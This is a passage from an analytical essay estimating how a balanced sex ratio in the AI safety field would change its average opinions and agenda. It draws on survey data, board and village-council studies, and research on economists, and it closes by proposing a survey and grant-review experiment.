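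Rethink Priorities replied that its surveys didn't fit this theory. Women were more supportive than men of regulation and a pause on AI research, and more inclined to expect harm from AI. This is good evidence that male messengers have not made women less receptive than men. But women might have been even more receptive if they had heard the same warnings from other women. The researchers pointed out that an experiment could test this fairly easily by giving people the same message from different messengers.

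When people explain why they reject warnings about AI risk, they mostly object to the message rather than the messengers. Rethink Priorities asked Americans who disagreed with a 2023 statement calling for action on extinction risk from AI to explain why. About 36% said other problems were more important, 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. The researchers found few differences between demographic groups, but the sample was too small to rule them out. They warned that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions, so some could have distrusted the messengers without saying so.

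*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also blames the message. It argues that people respond poorly when campaigners approach them directly about existential risk, and that prominent warnings have done little to increase public interest in regulating AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports more success with an argument for safety rules that began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to AI systems that had escaped their test environments, and only then to future catastrophes. This argument worked with conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups that summer.

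The gender of the people who speak about AI risk may affect recruitment more than opinion. A woman can agree with everything a speaker says about AI and still expect to feel out of place at a protest or research group where nearly everyone is a man. If she stays away for that reason, the field loses a possible member, though she would still be counted in polls as persuaded.

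## How much a different sex ratio would change the field's priorities

Raising women's share of the AI safety community from 10% to 50% would move its average opinion by 40% of the gap between women's and men's opinions, if nothing else changed. By that rule, a balanced field would probably be less optimistic about AI in general but about as worried about extinction as it is. Evidence from company boards, village councils and economics helps show how far to trust the rule.

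### The simple estimate

A group's average opinion is a weighted mix of its women's and men's averages. If women make up a share *w* of the group, and women average *F* while men average *M*, then:

group average = *w* × *F* + (1 − *w*) × *M*

When women replace men and everyone's opinions stay the same, the average therefore changes by:

change in average = change in *w* × (*F* − *M*)

In Pew Research Center's survey of AI experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. If women made up 10% of a group of such experts, 60.3% of the group would be optimistic (0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 63). If the group had equal numbers of men and women, 49.5% would be optimistic, about 11 points lower.

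Pew's totals provide a check on the method. Overall, 56% of the experts were optimistic, which is 7 points below the men's figure. The gap between men and women is 27 points, so women must account for about 7/27 = 26% of the weight in the total. The same calculation on two other survey questions gives 26% and 29%, and rounding can explain the difference.

The table applies the formula to this gap and to two others from earlier surveys. None of the three gaps comes from the AI safety community.

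| Opinion | Men | Women | Group with 10% women | Group with 50% women | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts who expect a positive effect on the country | 63% | 36% | 60.3% | 49.5% | −10.8 |
| AI researchers whose greatest worry is algorithmic bias | 4% | 8% | 4.4% | 6.0% | +1.6 |
| Americans at least somewhat concerned about extinction | 45% | 46% | 45.1% | 45.5% | +0.4 |

Even if men and women in the field have different priorities, changing the sex ratio can shift the average too little to notice. Suppose women in the field rate present-day harms 0.2 points higher than men on a five-point scale. Raising women's share from 10% to 50% would then raise the average by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.1, researchers would need to survey about 1,500 people before the change and another 1,500 after it just to reduce the margin of error to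 0.08 points.

The formula can also run backward, to find how large a gap would have to be to matter. The leaders at the 2026 summit gave a mean estimate of 34% for the chance of an existential catastrophe. If 10% of them were women, balancing the group would lower that mean to 24% only if the women's estimates averaged 25 points below the men's. Nobody has found a gap of that size on extinction. (The calculation works for means and percentages but not for medians, which don't combine this way.)

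### Who would join

Using the formula means assuming that the women who join will have the same mix of priorities as the women already there. Predictions based on women in general instead can be badly wrong, as Adams and Funk's survey of Swedish company directors shows.

Adams and Funk wrote to all 1,796 directors and chief executives of Sweden's listed companies in 2006, and 628 replied. In one question, respondents had to imagine that they had won a million kronor (about $120,000) and that a bank then offered them an investment equally likely to double or halve in value within two years. They could invest nothing, everything, or one of four amounts in between, so their answers fell on a scale from 1 to 6.

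Among directors not appointed by employees, women scored 0.31 points higher than men. Each point was worth 200,000 kronor, so women would have invested about 60,000 kronor more. The standard error was 0.17, so the true gap could be zero. The gap was no longer statistically significant when directors were compared within companies, accounting for age, family, education and board experience. But the women showed no sign of the greater caution that studies usually find among women. Women held about 17% of board seats, so a balanced board would raise their share by 33 percentage points. By the formula, it would invest about 0.33 × 60,000 = 20,000 kronor more per director, only 2% of the winnings.

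How women reach a board also matters. Swedish employees can appoint some directors, and the women they appointed were less willing to take risks than women hired through the ordinary market for directors. Norway's experience suggests that recruiting quickly can change which women join. Women held 9% of its board seats when the government passed a law requiring 40%, and a study that Adams and Funk cite found that the new female directors were younger and less experienced than existing directors. Adams and Funk expect women who join because of a quota to have values somewhere between those of existing female directors and those of women in general.

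AI safety could face the same problem. If it recruited a few more women from computer science, they would probably think much like the women already in the field. To reach 50%, it might have to recruit from law, social science or public health, and those women might differ more from the men. Suppose current women rate present-day harms 0.2 points higher than men, but the new women rate them 0.5 points higher. Raising women's share from 10% to 50% would then move the average by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, instead of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Men from those fields might also raise the average, in which case the change would be due more to training than to sex.

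If women who newly join the field differ from those already in it, the difference should show in their answers, provided researchers ask them early, before working in the field could change their views.

### Who sets the agenda

A few founders and funders may decide what the field works on, so an average that weights everyone equally could misstate the effect of a different sex ratio. Suppose such people hold 60% of the influence over the field's priorities and none of them changes. Balancing the sex ratio among everyone else would then shift Pew's measure of optimism, weighted by influence, by 0.4 × 0.4 × 27 = 4 points, instead of the 11 points expected if everyone had equal influence. Replacing one man who held half of the influence with a typical woman would shift it by 0.5 × 27 = 13.5 points, which is more than either.

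The best evidence that a leader's sex can change priorities comes from rural India. In 1993 a constitutional amendment required the states to reserve a third of village council headships for women. Each council covers about 10,000 people and manages local roads, water and other public works. Officials chose the reserved councils by taking every third one on an existing list, which was effectively random. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) could therefore compare the reserved councils with the rest and attribute the differences to the policy. Without random selection, a place that elected a woman might have had different priorities anyway.

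They studied 161 councils in a district of West Bengal and 100 hamlets in a district of Rajasthan. To find out what women and men wanted, they recorded the requests villagers had brought to their councils in the previous six months. The table compares these requests with what councils did over roughly two years.

| District and project | Share of women's public works requests | Share of men's | Result with headship reserved for a woman | Result without |
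|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Bengal: drinking water | 31% | 17% | 23.8 facilities built or repaired per village | 14.7 |
| Rajasthan: drinking water | 54% | 43% | 7.3 facilities built or repaired per hamlet | 4.7 |
| West Bengal: roads | 31% | 25% | 41% in good condition | 23% |
| Rajasthan: roads | 13% | 23% | 90% in good condition | 98% |

The results for roads are the most persuasive. Women in West Bengal asked for road work more than men did, partly because it employed them, and roads were better where a woman led the council. In Rajasthan, men wanted roads more because they traveled to find work, and roads were slightly worse where a woman led. A general difference in competence or honesty between male and female leaders could not easily explain these opposite results. Spending did not always follow this pattern. Men in West Bengal asked for irrigation far more often than women did,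 yet councils reserved for women leaders built about as much of it as other councils.

The female heads had less education and political experience than the male heads, which might have explained the results, but the pattern was the same when Chattopadhyay and Duflo compared councils led by women only with those whose male heads were also new to the job. The women led differently because their own preferences were closer to those of women in the district, not because they listened more closely to the women of a particular village.

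West Bengal first reserved a third of ordinary council seats for women, but not the position of council head. Women's share of councilors rose to 36% in 1993, but women led only 196 of 3,324 councils. People regarded the reform as a disappointment because only the head had effective power.

If a few leaders set AI safety's agenda, recruiting women into junior jobs could leave that agenda mostly unchanged. Surveys would then show the field's average opinion shifting while its grants and research topics stayed the same. At the MATS fellowship, women have made up a much smaller share of mentors than of applicants, and mentors have more say over what fellows work on.

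But the Indian result probably overstates what a female leader would change in AI safety. Council heads came from the general population of their villages, and nobody chose them for sharing their predecessors' views about water. A charity founded to prevent extinction would presumably appoint a woman who shared that goal. In the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Economists uncover gender gap in policy opinions* (2012), Mary McGarvey, an economist who studies gender gaps in her own profession, concedes that institutions that include women can still choose only people who share their beliefs.

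### Economists and the pull of the group

Economics resembles AI safety more closely than company boards or village councils do. Both are mostly male fields of technically trained people who chose to join and who argue about what society should do as well as about facts. Women's share of American doctorates in economics rose from 19.8% in 1988 to 34.4% in 2011, according to May (2013), *Different Sight Lines*.

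May and two colleagues surveyed a random sample of American Economic Association members with American doctorates, and controlled for when they earned their doctorates and where they worked. Women and men largely agreed on method and core principles, such as the value of mathematical models, but disagreed about policy. Women were 41 percentage points more likely to favor more progressive taxes, 32 points more likely to want a more equal distribution of income, and 20 points more likely to disagree that regulation is excessive.

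The sample had only 143 people, so the margin of error on a gap could be 16 points or more. The gap on taxes is too large to be due to chance, but the true gap on regulation may be much smaller than the measured one. If the gap on taxes held among new graduates, the 14.6-point rise in women's share of doctorates between 1988 and 2011 would have raised new graduates' average support for progressive taxes by about 6 points (0.146 × 41).

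A larger survey found smaller gaps. In 2017 and 2018, 2,425 economists in 19 countries chose between pairs of opposing statements. Javdani (2025), in *Engendering Pluralism in Economics*, compared women's answers with men's before and after accounting for where respondents placed themselves on the left-right political spectrum. The figures in the second column also account for personal and professional characteristics.

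| Statement | Women minus men (points) | After accounting for politics |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations make too much profit | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Discrimination is the main reason disadvantaged groups can't get ahead | 16.5 | 8 |
| Rising income inequality deserves serious attention | 9.9 | 3 (not significant) |
| Government regulation of business is necessary | 7 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Hard work is no guarantee of success | 3.2 (not significant) | −5 |

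Female economists were further to the left than male economists, which accounts for more than half of each of the first four gaps. AI safety is already largely left-leaning, so the politics-adjusted gaps in the second column may fit it better. If the field recruited women whose politics matched those of its men, a gap like the one on discrimination would shift the field's average by 0.4 × 8 = 3 points, compared with 7 for the unadjusted gap. But Javdani warns against treating politics as a rival explanation, since women's experiences may partly explain why they are more left-wing. If balancing the field also moved it to the left, the unadjusted gaps in the first column would apply.

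These surveys compare people at one time, so they can't show whether women change their minds after joining. Javdani cites a study by Zacchia of more than two decades of Italian economics publications, which found that as women's share of the profession grew, their research topics became more like men's and moved toward the mainstream. That result is worrying for anyone who expects recruiting women to broaden AI safety's agenda. If women who join lose half of their disagreement with the men, the 0.08-point shift becomes 0.04. Still, in a 1990s survey of economists that Javdani also describes, 76% of women agreed that the profession's gender composition influences what it studies, though 53% of men disagreed.

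Men might also change if more women joined the field. May cites experiments in which people prepared more thoroughly when they expected to work in a diverse group, and argues that such groups debate a wider range of options. If so, more women could change the field's priorities even if women and men started with the same opinions, and the formula would not account for this effect.

Some differences between male and female economists persist for years at the top of the profession. *Male and female voices in economics* (Sievertsen and Smith, 2022) examined two panels of leading economists, 53 in the United States and 51 in Europe, who are regularly asked whether they agree with statements about economic policy. After accounting for seniority, institution and citations, men were 9.4 percentage points more likely to give an opinion. Among those who gave one, men were 8.5 percentage points more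 likely to agree or disagree strongly. These gaps stayed fairly constant over as many as 150 questions, so the women did not come to answer more like the men with experience.

Women were 21% of the panelists but gave only 14% of the strong opinions, so their share of a group can overstate their influence. In Economics Observatory's *How can we give women equal voice in economics?*, Sievertsen and Smith estimate that if the person with the strongest and most confident opinion were always the one heard, women on a balanced panel would be heard 43% of the time. In Pew's figures, giving women 43% of the weight instead of 50% would reduce the change in optimism by less than 2 points, so women's tendency to give fewer strong opinions matters much less than their unequal share of the top jobs.

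They also imagine reversing the panel's sex ratio. "Uncertain" would then be the most common answer to more questions, and fewer questions would produce a strong consensus. Similarly, a more female AI safety field might hold much the same opinions less firmly. That would fit the less extreme forecasts women gave in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Whether it would be an improvement depends on how much confidence the evidence justifies.

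The panels provide little evidence that women reach different conclusions. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) studied the American panel and found broad agreement, particularly on well-researched questions. Where panelists disagreed, their sex and other observable characteristics didn't predict their views, though men were slightly more likely to express an opinion. The panel had so few women that the study could have missed a moderate gap. Still, it is plausible that men and women differed more in the surveys on taxes and discrimination, because those questions depend more on values. If so, having more women in AI safety would be more likely to change how the field ranks extinction against discrimination than how it judges whether a monitoring technique works.

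### A study that would answer the question

The most useful first step would be a large survey of the AI safety community. Researchers could build a list of members from staff pages, published papers, grants and fellowships, instead of relying on whoever reads a forum. Because women are scarce, they would then invite every woman and a random sample of men. They would use the formula above to restore the true ratio when calculating averages.

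The survey would need about 120 women and 120 men to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 on a five-point scale, assuming a standard deviation of 1.1. A gap of 0.2 would require about 475 of each. The field may not have that many women who would answer, so the smallest gaps may be impossible to detect, though they would also have the smallest effect on the field's priorities.

A survey of the AI safety field should ask separately how likely respondents think extinction is and how much they worry about it, and it should ask about particular present-day harms. Respondents could also divide an imaginary $100 million among causes and remedies, because on a rating scale they can call everything important. Pew asked AI experts and the public many of the same questions, and this survey should also include the public. If women and men differed in the public but not in the field, the likely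 reason would be selection into the field or adaptation to it.

Besides gender, the survey should record when people entered the field, what they studied, where they work and how engaged they are. A gap between women and men may actually be a gap between lawyers and programmers. Engagement matters too, because effective altruists' priorities differ far more by engagement than by gender. Recruiting less engaged people of both sexes could therefore change the field's priorities more than changing its sex ratio would.

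Interviewing the same people each year, starting when they apply, would show which of the possible errors affect the simple estimate. If the new women differed from earlier recruits, their first answers would differ too, and if they adopted the group's views, their answers would move toward the men's over the next few years. Researchers would also have to follow people who left, to avoid mistaking departures for changes of mind.

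Researchers would still need to compare the survey with what the field does. They could classify each organization's grants, job openings and papers by topic every year, then check whether the mix of topics changed after women joined the staff or a woman took charge. This comparison would be weaker than the one in India, because organizations that appoint women may already be changing direction.

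A funder could come closer to the Indian design by experimenting with its own grant reviews. It could send the same 200 proposals to two sets of panels, one in which a fifth of the reviewers are women and one in which three fifths are, and randomly assign reviewers from people with similar expertise. If the panels with more women repeatedly chose more work on deepfakes or discrimination, the sex ratio would be the likely cause. If both sets chose much the same projects, adding women from the field's current pool of reviewers would probably do little to change its priorities.
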